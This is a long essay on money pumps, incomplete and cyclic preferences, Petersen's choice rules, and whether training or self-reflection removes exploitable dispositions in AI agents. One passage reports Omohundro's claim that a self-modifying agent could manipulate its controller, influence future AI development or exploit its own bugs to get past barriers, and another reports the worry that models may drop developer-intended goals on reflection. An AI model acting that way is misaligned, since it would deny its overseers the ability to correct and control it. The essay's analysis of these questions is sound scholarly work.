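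In those cases the agent might do better to fix all its flaws at once. Suppose it has 10,000 exploitable dispositions, each expected to cost it one cent. None of them justifies a ten-cent repair, but a single change that removed them all would be worth making at any price below $100. Replacing its preferences with a utility function would be such a change, and Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects self-improving systems to make it. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies this step as a key assumption of his argument.

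The general repair also has a drawback. Bales notes that calculating expected utilities exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes finely enough between states of the world. Some researchers argue that even behaving as if one had calculated them is intractable. The agent could use a coarser picture of the world and lose detail that might matter to its decisions, or it could approximate the calculation and keep some of its flaws. Bales considers this drawback real but not decisive.

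An agent also has to pay for the search before it knows whether there is anything to find. If it has a chance q of finding a flaw, and repairing that flaw would save it pL − K, then the search is worth making only if it costs less than

q × (pL − K)

If examining itself has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving the agent $50, the agent should spend less than 50 cents on it. Bales adds that the agent could put the same effort to other uses, such as learning more about financial markets to protect itself against traders who know more than it does. He allows that this objection might not apply to a system with enough resources to make every improvement, but notes that we may never see such a system.

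Often the agent can wait to repair the preference until someone starts exploiting it. If a money pump takes a cent per swap, an agent that monitors its balance might notice after 30 swaps and repair the preference then. It would have lost 30 cents of a possible $10, so L in the inequality should be 30 cents. Waiting is riskier if the agent could lose a large sum at once, as it could with Gustafsson's upfront fee.

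Some dispositions that can lead an agent to act against its own interests still benefit it overall. Omohundro describes an example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, of a system that changes itself to value revenge against anyone who harms it, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and lets others know. The threat of revenge can prevent the harm. K has to include any such benefit that the agent would lose by removing the disposition.

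Finally, the agent could make a mistake in the repair. Omohundro himself calls self-modification a sensitive action, because a system that subtly changed its goals by mistake might then behave very badly, from its present perspective, for the rest of its existence. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that optimise imperfectly and have incomplete knowledge. Such an agent would have to count the risk of a bad edit as a further reason against the repair.

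### A successor that wants the wrong thing

Bales identifies another drawback, which arises even if the repair works perfectly. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is changing how its successor will be trained. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. But the original agent prefers C to A, so from that agent's point of view the successor is paying to make things worse.

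The builder would have the same problem if it gave up a different preference. If it reversed its preference for A over B, the successor would pay for B when the builder wanted A. Making the successor indifferent between A and C wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent with transitive preferences that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The builder could make the successor indifferent between all three, so that it would never pay for a swap, but then it would have no reason to choose A over B even when both were free.

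How much this matters depends on the choices the successor will meet. An invented example gives some figures:

| What the successor meets | Cost of keeping the cycle | Cost of ranking A over B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate occasions on which it holds C and can pay a cent for A | nothing | $2, plus the harm of having A instead of C |
| An exploiter who offers 1,000 swaps at a cent each | $10 | at most 2 cents in fees |

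A builder with cyclic preferences would do better, by its own standard, to give them to the agent it builds if it expects that agent to face mostly separate choices, but it has good reason to remove them if it expects exploiters.

Bales says in a footnote that his argument assumes the builder cares about outcomes in an agent-neutral way, meaning that it prefers C to A no matter who makes the choice or ends up with the item. If the builder cares only about which item it holds itself, it has no reason to mind when its successor swaps C for A. But then it may not mind if somebody exploits its successor either. Without the assumption, the builder no longer objects to the repair, but it also has much less reason to make it.

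An agent that edits itself is in a similar position if it judges its future by its present preferences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Omohundro's argument that intelligent systems will preserve their goals, and looks for situations where the argument fails. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Otherwise the agent might switch to a goal that is easier to achieve.

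An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function to apply, but it could still judge each proposed edit by its current preferences. It would see its edited self much as Bales's builder sees the successor. Omohundro expects self-improving systems both to make their preferences coherent and to protect them from modification. These expectations conflict for an agent with incoherent preferences, because it can make them coherent only by giving up a preference it currently holds.

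Bales doubts that we should expect AI systems to edit themselves to avoid exploitation. But lack of access to its own code might not stop an agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* points out that it could manipulate the person who controls it, influence the development of a future AI or exploit its own bugs. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. However, an agent would try to get around such barriers only if it wanted to make the change, and Bales's builder may not want to.

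### Dominion cards and GPT-4

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, asked two language models whether they wanted to remove cycles from their own stated preferences. They used Dominion, a card game in which players add cards to their decks and must keep judging which card is worth most. For each test, the researchers drew six cards at random from one of the game's standard sets, described a state of play, and asked the model which card it would rather have from each possible pair. They then found all the cycles in its answers and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular one.

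The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lucassen and colleagues phrased the final question in three ways, and for each they asked both whether to keep the cycle and whether to remove it, so a model that simply tended to answer yes would contradict itself. They averaged the results over 50 random sets of cards for each of the six wordings. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo under every wording. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove the cycle every time.

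To check that the models were competent at the game, Lucassen and colleagues tested them on four pairs in which one card is strictly better, such as Gold and Silver. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 400 trials and GPT-3.5-turbo in 389. The researchers concluded that incompetence at the game did not explain the cycles. This conclusion may be premature, because a model could reliably choose Gold over Silver and still have no clear method for ranking cards whose value depends on the rest of the deck.

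GPT-4 answered as Omohundro would predict of a model that has found a cycle in its preferences, but the experimenters had pointed the cycle out to it. The game also had a clear objective. A player wants cards in order to win, so a cycle among cards is a mistake about what helps to win, and correcting it sacrifices nothing the player cares about. If Bales's builder wants C rather than A for its own sake, removing its cycle could mean giving up something it cares about. GPT-4 also gave up nothing by saying that it would remove the cycle, so the experiment did not test whether it would give anything up to do so.

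Nobody modified either model, and GPT-4 may have been repeating the common claim that circular preferences are irrational. A stronger test would require a model to give something up to make the change, then offer it the same choices again. Both models are also several generations old, so the difference between them is now of historical interest. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

Lucassen and colleagues suggest a more worrying possibility, that more advanced models may be more likely to abandon the goals their developers intended if they would change those goals on reflection. They also suggest why a model might reflect without being asked. An agent working on a long task has a stack of plans, from its overall goal down to its next action. To do well, it must be able to drop a plan that isn't working. Ideally, it would step back to a higher level of the stack whenever replanning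 from there, with what it knows now, would change its next action. An agent that did this thoroughly might eventually reconsider the goals at the top of the stack.

Lucassen and colleagues used quadratic equations to test a simple form of the ability to switch approaches. They told each model to start by factoring, chose equations that it couldn't solve that way, and let it switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. At intervals they interrupted the model to ask whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another experiment, models chose repeatedly between three levers with average payoffs of 50, 100 and 150. None of the four models tested reliably settled on the best lever, and the researchers saw no obvious trend in the ability to switch as models grew.

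Giving up on factoring is very different from giving up a basic preference. Even if the skill generalised, the agent would tend to miss an unexploited disposition. Under this rule, it reconsiders only when doing so would change what it does next. If nobody is offering the coffee drinker a swap, dropping her preference for three lumps over one would not change what she does next, so the rule gives her no reason to think about that preference until the offers begin.

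### Programs that rewrite their own code

A program can also rewrite itself without examining its preferences. For example, a coding agent might propose changes to its own code while a second program runs each new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and keeps the version only if it scores higher.

Suppose this agent has a habit of converting its files from format A to format B, then to C, then back to A. If the conversions make the agent miss the benchmark's time limit, a version without the habit will score higher, and the second program will keep that version. Suppose the agent also has cyclic preferences between three payment plans, but none of the test problems involves paying for anything. Removing that cycle leaves the score unchanged, so the second program discards the repair, even if the agent proposed it after working out that the cycle could cost it money. A looser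 rule that kept any version scoring at least as well would keep the repair, but it would also keep a version with a new cycle that doesn't affect the score.

Such a system resembles training more than reflection, even though the agent writes every edit itself. Reflection would decide the matter only if the agent kept edits because of its own reasoning about them. Omohundro describes a theoretical algorithm, published by Marcus Hutter in 2002, that works somewhat like this. It runs the best method it has found so far while searching for a proof that some other method is better. A proof can cover situations that have never come up, so an agent built on this principle could in theory repair a disposition that had never harmed it.

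Omohundro says that Hutter's result isn't directly practical. It also applies only to well-defined problems, which already have a settled standard for what counts as a better method. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such standard for those three options. It would have to decide what it wanted before it could prove that a particular ranking was an improvement.

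## Avoiding the loss while keeping the preference

An agent that cannot decide which of its preferences to give up may be able to keep them all and still avoid the loss. Its choices depend on both its preferences and the rule it uses to act on them, so changing only the rule may be enough. This is easiest when the loss comes from a gap in its preferences, meaning a pair of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

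### The money pump for incomplete preferences

A traveller holds A, a ticket for a week by the sea. B is a ticket for a week in the mountains, and A− is the sea ticket with £10 less money. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them, because she finds the two holidays too different for £10 to make her prefer one.

A dealer offers her B in exchange for her sea ticket, A, at no charge. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. He then offers her the ticket back for £10, and she has no preference against that either. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the same ticket and £10 less (A−), when she could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

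The coffee drinker wanted every swap she made, but the traveller can refuse either offer without acting against any preference, so the dealer cannot be sure she will accept both. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a money pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss, and "non-forcing" if they only permit it. If the traveller tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she accepts both offers one time in four, and the dealer makes £2.50 on average.

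Gustafsson's case for the other three axioms also depends on whether this pump works. He notes that his pumps for those axioms assume complete preferences, so they don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley adds that no theorem shows this either. The theorem that connects the axioms with expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved, is not about dominated strategies.

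The traveller could protect herself by refusing every swap that she doesn't positively prefer. Many people seem to do something like this, and *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) traces the habit of sticking with the status quo to rational choice with incomplete preferences. But the habit can make people miss out on money. If the dealer's second offer had been the sea ticket plus £10 in exchange for the mountain ticket, she would have missed a free £10 by refusing the first swap.

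### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley has a less wasteful remedy, which he restates in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent that has turned down an option should not settle on anything it strictly disprefers to that option. Applied to the traveller, the policy works like this:

| The dealer offers | She has already turned down | The policy allows her to end up with |
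|---|---|---|
| B for A | nothing | A or B |
| A for B and £10 | A | B only |

Accepting the second offer would give her A−, which is worse than the A she turned down. She therefore keeps B, which she doesn't consider worse than anything else she could have had. Her preferences haven't changed. If a stranger lets her choose between B and A− tomorrow, unconnected to any earlier offer, she may still take either.

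The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. Forbidding Y would go against her preferences only if she also preferred Y to Z. But then she would prefer X to Z as well, so both remaining options would be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and not turned X down.

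This reasoning can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose the mountain hotel burns down after she has given up her sea ticket, and the dealer will now either sell her the sea ticket back for £10 or refund her £5 for the whole holiday. If she prefers A to both, the policy rules out both, and she needs another rule to choose between them. Thornley would blame her ignorance, not her preferences. That seems right, since the fire could also have left someone with complete preferences worse off.

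### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen gives a more general rule and proves several results about it. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available option, then any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. The usual rule for incomplete preferences allows both X and Z, but Strong Maximality allows only X, because the agent considers Z exactly as good as Y, which it has eliminated.

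Petersen's version for a series of choices is Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

When the dealer makes his second offer, keeping B and taking A− both meet the first condition. But a plan ending with A− was unacceptable at the start because the traveller could have kept A, while a plan ending with B was acceptable. The second condition therefore rules out taking A−. This condition works as a tie-breaker, so DSM never requires an agent to choose something it disprefers.

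The preferences need not be transitive, but they must satisfy a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If the agent considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last to the first. What Petersen can then prove depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It looks only at the next step | No pump can force it into a loss | It uses Strong Maximality and faces no uncertainty |
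| It makes a fresh plan at every step | It never follows a dominated plan | It uses DSM, and the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| It reasons backwards from the last choice | It never follows a dominated plan | It uses DSM; chances may depend on its plans |

The last result allows the chance of an offer to depend on the agent's plans. This matters because a dealer who had read the agent's code might make his first offer only if he could see that the agent would accept the second.

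For uncertain cases, Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, that it has exact probabilities, and that it evaluates a plan by what the plan prescribes in each contingency. An agent could violate any of these assumptions. But none of them requires complete preferences, so the results refute the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences must pursue dominated strategies. In a later article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, Petersen looks for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with transitive but incomplete preferences.

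### Trammelling

An agent following DSM avoids losses, but over many choices it might come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. Losing the gaps in the agent's preferences would be a problem for anyone who wants to keep them, as Thornley does in his proposal for AI agents that accept being shut down.

Petersen and his co-author on this point, Eric Chen, argue that trammelling does not occur in an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up only because it has already picked arbitrarily between two plans that were both acceptable at the start. Walking towards the hay did not make the mule prefer it. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

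He does have theorems for agents that face choices they never considered. If new choices appear but the possible outcomes are the same as before, the agent can still choose arbitrarily wherever it could at the start. Trammelling begins when new outcomes appear. Suppose the traveller swapped A for B, thinking this was the only offer, and the dealer then offered her A−. To be sure she doesn't end up worse off than she could have been, she must now refuse A− every time, although she has no preference between it and B.

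Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. He sorts the options into classes, so that the agent can compare two options only if they are in the same class. If the traveller's options are sea, mountain and city holidays at various prices, there are three classes. However many surprises she meets, her choice will stay arbitrary between at least three options, the best holiday of each kind.

The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, but many ordinary gaps violate this assumption. Perhaps £10 would not tempt the traveller from the mountains to the sea, but £5,000 would. She can then compare the mountain ticket with the sea ticket plus £5,000, and can compare that with the sea ticket alone, but she still can't compare the two tickets by themselves. Her options don't divide into separate classes, so the limit doesn't apply to her. It does apply to an agent whose gaps remain however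 much one option improves.

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that DSM only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth cares about what the agent does, so it does not reassure him that other plans were once permissible.

Petersen replies that one choice tells us little about the next. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, B and an improved A may take the improved A when it sees the same menu again. In a holiday version of another of his examples, the traveller chooses two holidays. Her first choice is between the sea and the mountains plus £10, and her second is between the sea plus £10 and the mountains. DSM allows her to choose the mountains both times. Someone who mistook her gap for indifference would wrongly rule this out. He would think that the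 sea alone is as good to her as the mountains plus £10, and so better than the mountains alone, and he would conclude that she would never choose the mountains alone over the sea plus £10.

Someone else could say afterwards that she must have preferred mountains all along. That ranking fits her two choices, but it wouldn't reliably predict her choice next year, when she may go to the sea.

Bales suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness still succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour, whether or not it succeeds as an argument about rationality. He has a good case within a single series of offers. Once the traveller has swapped A for B, an observer who models her as preferring B to A and A to A− will correctly predict that she refuses the dealer's second offer. But the observer could not have known which ranking to use before the swap, and no single ranking predicts what she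 will do on many separate occasions. A complete ranking therefore predicts such an agent well only where the agent's early choices determine its later ones.

### The case for completing the preferences

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. Wentworth once thought that such an agent need not be doing anything wrong, but the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise.

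Their example treats one agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of two. John and David share a pizza, and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They agree that cheese is worst and sausage is best, but they value the toppings in between differently:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto, so that some of their mushroom pizzas become anchovy and some of their anchovy pizzas become pepperoni.

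The contract has to be balanced. Suppose, for example, that on 20 out of 100 evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
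| John gives up his; David gives up his with a chance of one in four | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would refuse the full contract because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. Under the random contract, they expect as many anchovy pizzas as before, and 20 mushroom pizzas are replaced with pepperoni, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this from the traveller to any agent with strongly incomplete preferences, meaning one that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and some third option. For any such trio, they argue, the agent can adjust its chances of accepting swaps into and out of the third option so that it expects to have that option as often as before, but the better of the other two more often and the worse less often. They also show that preferences without any such trio fit a utility function. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences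 can therefore keep gaining by committing itself to more complete ones until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

They present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The two must also agree on how likely the various offers are, or they may not find a contract that suits both. If they might accept a worse pizza in order to trade it for a better one later, the argument has to use the value of each pizza at each moment, which changes as time runs out.

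Thornley's reply focuses on the veto, which makes John and David lose because they judge each swap by itself. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will come after the offer of anchovy, following the rule gets them from mushroom to pepperoni without a contract.

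Thornley thinks that agents unaware of a missed gain have no reason to change either. The pressure would have to come from someone who sees further, such as a designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences, and Thornley allows that training might act like such a designer. But even a far-sighted designer might gain nothing. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, with an even chance that choosing A means missing an improved A and an even chance that choosing B means missing an improved B. Whichever option the designer picks, the agent misses an improvement half the time.

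Wentworth answers that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. When John and David are offered anchovy, they may not know whether they will ever be offered pepperoni. Thornley replies that they can treat anchovy as a gamble that may lead to pepperoni, and apply the rule to gambles. This seems to meet the objection about losses. It also brings the two positions closer than they sound. If John and David could compare whole policies in advance, the Caprice Rule would forbid them to keep both vetoes, because the random contract is better for both of them. They might then adopt the contract or an equivalent.

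Wentworth suggests that the Caprice Rule still completes an agent's preferences, one decision at a time. Thornley accepts that the rule can make those preferences more complete, but thinks that completing them fully would require a very wide range of choices and might never happen. He also concedes that an agent following the rule may be indifferent to completing its preferences, so it would have no reason to resist if something else pushed it to complete them.

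Wentworth himself concedes that if some trade has no chance of coming up, the agent will be indifferent between its original preferences and the completed ones, because the completion only adds a preference it will never act on. He doubts that this matters much in a large world with many opportunities to trade. But it means that the incentive he and Lorell describe comes from offers the agent expects to meet, just as the waste in the hospital budget came from options Robert really had.

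### Cycles, gambles and resolute choice

These approaches help the coffee drinker less than they help the traveller. Her preferences violate Suzumura's condition, so Petersen's results don't cover her. Bradley's rule would eliminate all three of her options, the cups with one, two and three lumps, because for each cup she prefers one of the others.

Thornley's policy would save her money, but unlike the traveller, she would have to refuse something she wants. After she has paid a cent to swap one lump for three, the café owner offers her two lumps for another cent. She has turned down one lump and prefers it to two, so the policy forbids the swap and she stops at three lumps, even though she prefers two lumps to three.

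According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Most decision theorists ask only that it be possible to complete them without violating a requirement such as transitivity. The traveller meets this standard because she could rank the mountains above both sea tickets. The coffee drinker doesn't, because her preferences already contain a cycle that filling in gaps can't remove.

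An agent with preferences like hers can still avoid losses through resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best, assuming it will carry the plan out, and then does so even if it would later rather do something else. Against the café owner who charges a cent to go away, the coffee drinker could resolve to refuse every offer and keep her cup for free. She would then have to turn down his offer of three lumps for her one. She would also have no best plan, because her preferences among the plans that end with one, two and three lumps form the same cycle as her preferences among the cups. She would have to pick a plan arbitrarily and stick to it even though she preferred another.

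Resolute choice suits violations of independence better, because the agent usually does have a favourite plan. Arbital's agent with the two dice, for example, wants the switch at B until the first die comes up 9, and then wants it at A. What it does with the switch depends on how it plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | It pays to move the switch to B, and pays to move it back if the first die is a 9 | A 10% chance of $1 million, less one or two cents |
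| It foresees its change of mind | It leaves the switch at A | A 10% chance of $1 million |
| It is resolute | It moves the switch to B and leaves it there | A 9% chance of $5 million, less one cent |

Only the first agent follows a dominated strategy. The second takes its own later choices as given when it plans, so it gives up the gamble it liked best. Economists call this consistent planning, and *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) analyses it for agents that violate a close relative of independence. The resolute agent gets that gamble, but if the first die comes up 9, it must pass up a guaranteed million dollars that it would by then prefer.

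The traveller may not escape this problem entirely. *Negative Dominance* is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with preference gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both this principle and independence, and treats this as a reason to explore giving up independence. An agent that gave up independence would keep its gaps without loss here but would need resolve in other situations.

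### What the remedy costs

All these remedies make a choice depend on more than the options in front of the agent. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, explains that this makes choices harder to compute. Agents often solve long problems by dynamic programming, working out the best action for each later situation before moving to earlier ones. Suppose an agent holds one of three items and will receive 20 offers that it can accept or refuse. If only its current item matters, it can solve 60 small problems, one for each item at each offer. If its history matters too, it may have to compare over a million whole plans. Jaffray proposes tractable forms of resolute choice in which the decision maker's successive selves cooperate, and these still prevent money pumps.

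Even the traveller needs some memory. She has to remember only the best option of each kind that she has turned down, but if she forgets the sea ticket, A− becomes acceptable again. An AI agent would have the same problem if it restarted between the dealer's two offers with no record of the first, or if a copy of it took over the mountain ticket without being told where it came from. An exploiter who knew about such gaps in the agent's records would therefore target them.

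The traveller loses nothing by committing to her plan, because she has no wish to break it. The agent with the switch does want to break its plan, so the policy protects it only if something holds it to its earlier choice. It also has to decide how far that choice binds it when something unexpected happens. Hill (2019) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that consistency over time concerns plans for the contingencies a decision maker envisages. On that view, an agent that receives an offer it never thought of can respond to it afresh without breaking any plan. That would spare the surprised traveller from trammelling, but it would also let the dealer take the £10.

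Whether an agent with such a policy still has an exploitable disposition depends on how it chooses overall, not only on its preferences. If the traveller reliably remembers her past choices and foresees later offers, no series of offers will leave her with less than she could have had, so she no longer has the disposition, although the gap in her preferences remains. The coffee drinker who keeps to a plan has also lost the disposition, yet she would still choose two lumps over three if those were the only options. If the traveller lost her record of past choices, or the coffee drinker stopped keeping to her plan, the same preferences would make her exploitable again.

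Such a policy also takes less work to adopt than the repairs that Bales and Omohundro discuss, at least for gaps. The agent doesn't have to search for its gaps or decide how to fill them, because one rule covers them all, including those it has never noticed. But it has to keep the record for as long as it runs, which is worthwhile only if it expects offers like the dealer's.

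## When training reaches a disposition and when it does not

An agent may lose an exploitable disposition without noticing it, because developers can change the agent from outside. Bales calls the work and resources that go into making a system capable *optimisation power*. This includes developers' efforts and selection among systems, sometimes with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best. AI systems will also contribute, for example by generating training data or discovering better training methods. If exploitability makes a system less competent, all of this effort tends to reduce it.

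### The optimisation argument

Yudkowsky doesn't think the kind of optimisation developers use matters much. His Arbital article describes an agent that pays to flip a switch and pays again to flip it back. If the agent can plan, it would prefer to stop. Reinforcement learning would reward it for stopping, and an evolutionary algorithm would give a higher score to a variant that had stopped. His one condition is that the agent can drop the habit with a reasonable amount of computation.

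He then argues that people should not expect to be able to name, in advance, any particular large incoherence in a highly optimised agent. He reasons that the agent can also foresee any incoherence simple enough for a person to foresee, and can eliminate it beforehand. An incoherence big enough for a person to care about also does enough damage to be worth eliminating.

A capable agent could plausibly find any cycle that a person could. The claim about damage is weaker, because a predictable cycle can be harmless. We can predict the coffee drinker's circle of cups, but it does her no damage while nobody offers her a swap. Grace's reconstruction of the wider argument, published by AI Impacts, has a similar gap. It starts from the claim that an incoherent agent will make strictly worse choices "at least in some situations, though they may not arise", and infers that advanced AI will avoid such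 choices because the processes that produce it will have optimised it for choosing well. But those processes act on choices the agent makes, and it makes none in situations that don't arise. The argument needs a further reason to think that optimisation would also change what the agent would choose in those situations.

### How much each situation counts

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and repeats. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the *return* as the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many training methods adjust the agent in whatever direction would raise its expected return. Richard Sutton and colleagues published a formula for that direction in 1999, the policy gradient theorem, which *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling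 Hypothesis* (2026) applies to language models. With a finite number of situations and actions, it reads:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a)

- θ is the list of numbers in the agent that training can change, such as the weights of a neural network.
- J(θ) is the agent's expected return with those numbers.
- ∇ means the rate at which a quantity changes as each number in θ increases slightly, so ∇J(θ) is the direction of fastest improvement.
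- s is a situation, which can include a record of earlier offers, and a is an action.
- π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the agent does a in situation s. These probabilities together make up its policy.
- Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it does a in s and then carries on as usual.
- ρ(s) is the weight of situation s, which depends on how often the agent reaches it.

The weight has a formula of its own:

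ρ(s) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s)

P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in situation s at step t, given how it currently chooses. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a visit at step 10 counts about 35% as much as one at step 0. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) multiplies the sum by 1 − γ so that the weights add to one. This scaling doesn't affect comparisons between situations.

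The effect on the gradient of what the agent would do in situation s is multiplied by ρ(s). If a losing series of offers never occurs in training, ρ(s) is zero for every situation in the series, so those situations add nothing to the gradient, however much the agent would lose. Choices after a training episode ends do not affect the gradient either. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) excludes the final state from the states that matter for improving a policy, because actions there do not affect the return.

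Suppose an agent meets a money pump once in a million training episodes and loses 1 unit of reward to it. Removing the exploitable disposition would raise its expected reward per episode by 0.000001. A routine improvement, such as handling files slightly better, might raise it by 0.001.

| How often the pump occurs in training | Loss each time | Expected gain from removing the disposition | Compared with the routine improvement |
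|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million episodes | 1 | 0.000001 | a thousandth |
| Once in a million episodes | 1,000 | 0.001 | equal |
| Once in a thousand episodes | 1 | 0.001 | equal |
| Never | 1,000,000 | 0 | nothing |

Even the thousandth is more than developers would usually see. They estimate the gradient from the episodes they run, and in 100,000 episodes there is a 90% chance that the pump never comes up and so contributes nothing to their estimate. Selection among finished systems is even less sensitive. If scores vary by about 1 from one episode to the next, averaging over a million episodes leaves an uncertainty of about 0.001 in the average score. Reducing this to 0.000001 would take about a trillion episodes.

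A firm disposition is also harder to train away than a wavering one. If a single number in θ controls the probability x of accepting the offer through an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope of that curve is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 for an agent that accepts half the time and about 0.01 for one that accepts 99% of the time. The same pump therefore changes the firm agent about a twenty-fifth as fast, because that agent rarely tries refusing.

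*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines a *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which measures how badly training covers the situations that matter. It is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often a policy reaches a situation to how often training starts there. If a losing series makes up one in a thousand situations in use but one in a million training starts, the coefficient is at least 1,000. If training never starts there, the coefficient is infinite. Many proofs that training will find a good policy depend on this coefficient, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes, and they guarantee nothing when it is infinite.

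Developers could in theory start training equally often in every situation, which would keep the coefficient no larger than the number of situations. But there are about 3.5 billion possible histories of 20 offers, each for one of three items. Even without a guarantee, training could still remove the disposition by changing something else.

### Removal by generalisation

If an agent stored its choice for each situation as a separate entry in a table, training would leave the entries for unvisited situations unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so correcting its choice in one situation can change its choice in another.

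The coding agent that wastes time converting files in a circle would also swap three payment plans in a circle, but the payment plans never come up in training. Suppose its inclination to make a pointless file conversion is the sum of a general pull towards swapping and a pull specific to files. Its inclination to swap payment plans is the sum of the same general pull and a pull specific to payments. If training lowers the first sum by 2 by lowering each part by 1, the inclination to swap payment plans also falls by 1. It would not fall if the two sums had no part in common. If wasteful swaps share a part with useful ones, training may raise that part again.

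Yudkowsky expects an agent to use many of the same pieces of thinking across different choices. *Agency and Coherence*, an essay on an online forum, quotes his example of an agent that pays five apples on Monday for something it exchanges for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. He thinks training that stops such trades makes the small pieces of the agent's thinking consistent with one another, and that much of the agent's power comes from this consistency. If he is right, the agent will use the same pieces in choices that training never tested. But this can remove a particular cycle of trades only if training corrected the pieces that produce it.

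An agent might also learn to plan on one set of tasks and then use that skill to avoid a pump it has never encountered. For example, the coding agent might learn to work out where a sequence of conversions will end before starting it. If it did the same with payment plans, it would see that three paid swaps lead back to the plan it already has. But it would have to apply the skill to payments, know roughly what offers were coming, and have a consistent way to compare the results. The coffee drinker lacked only a consistent way to compare results, so foresight did not protect her from the pump with the upfront fee.

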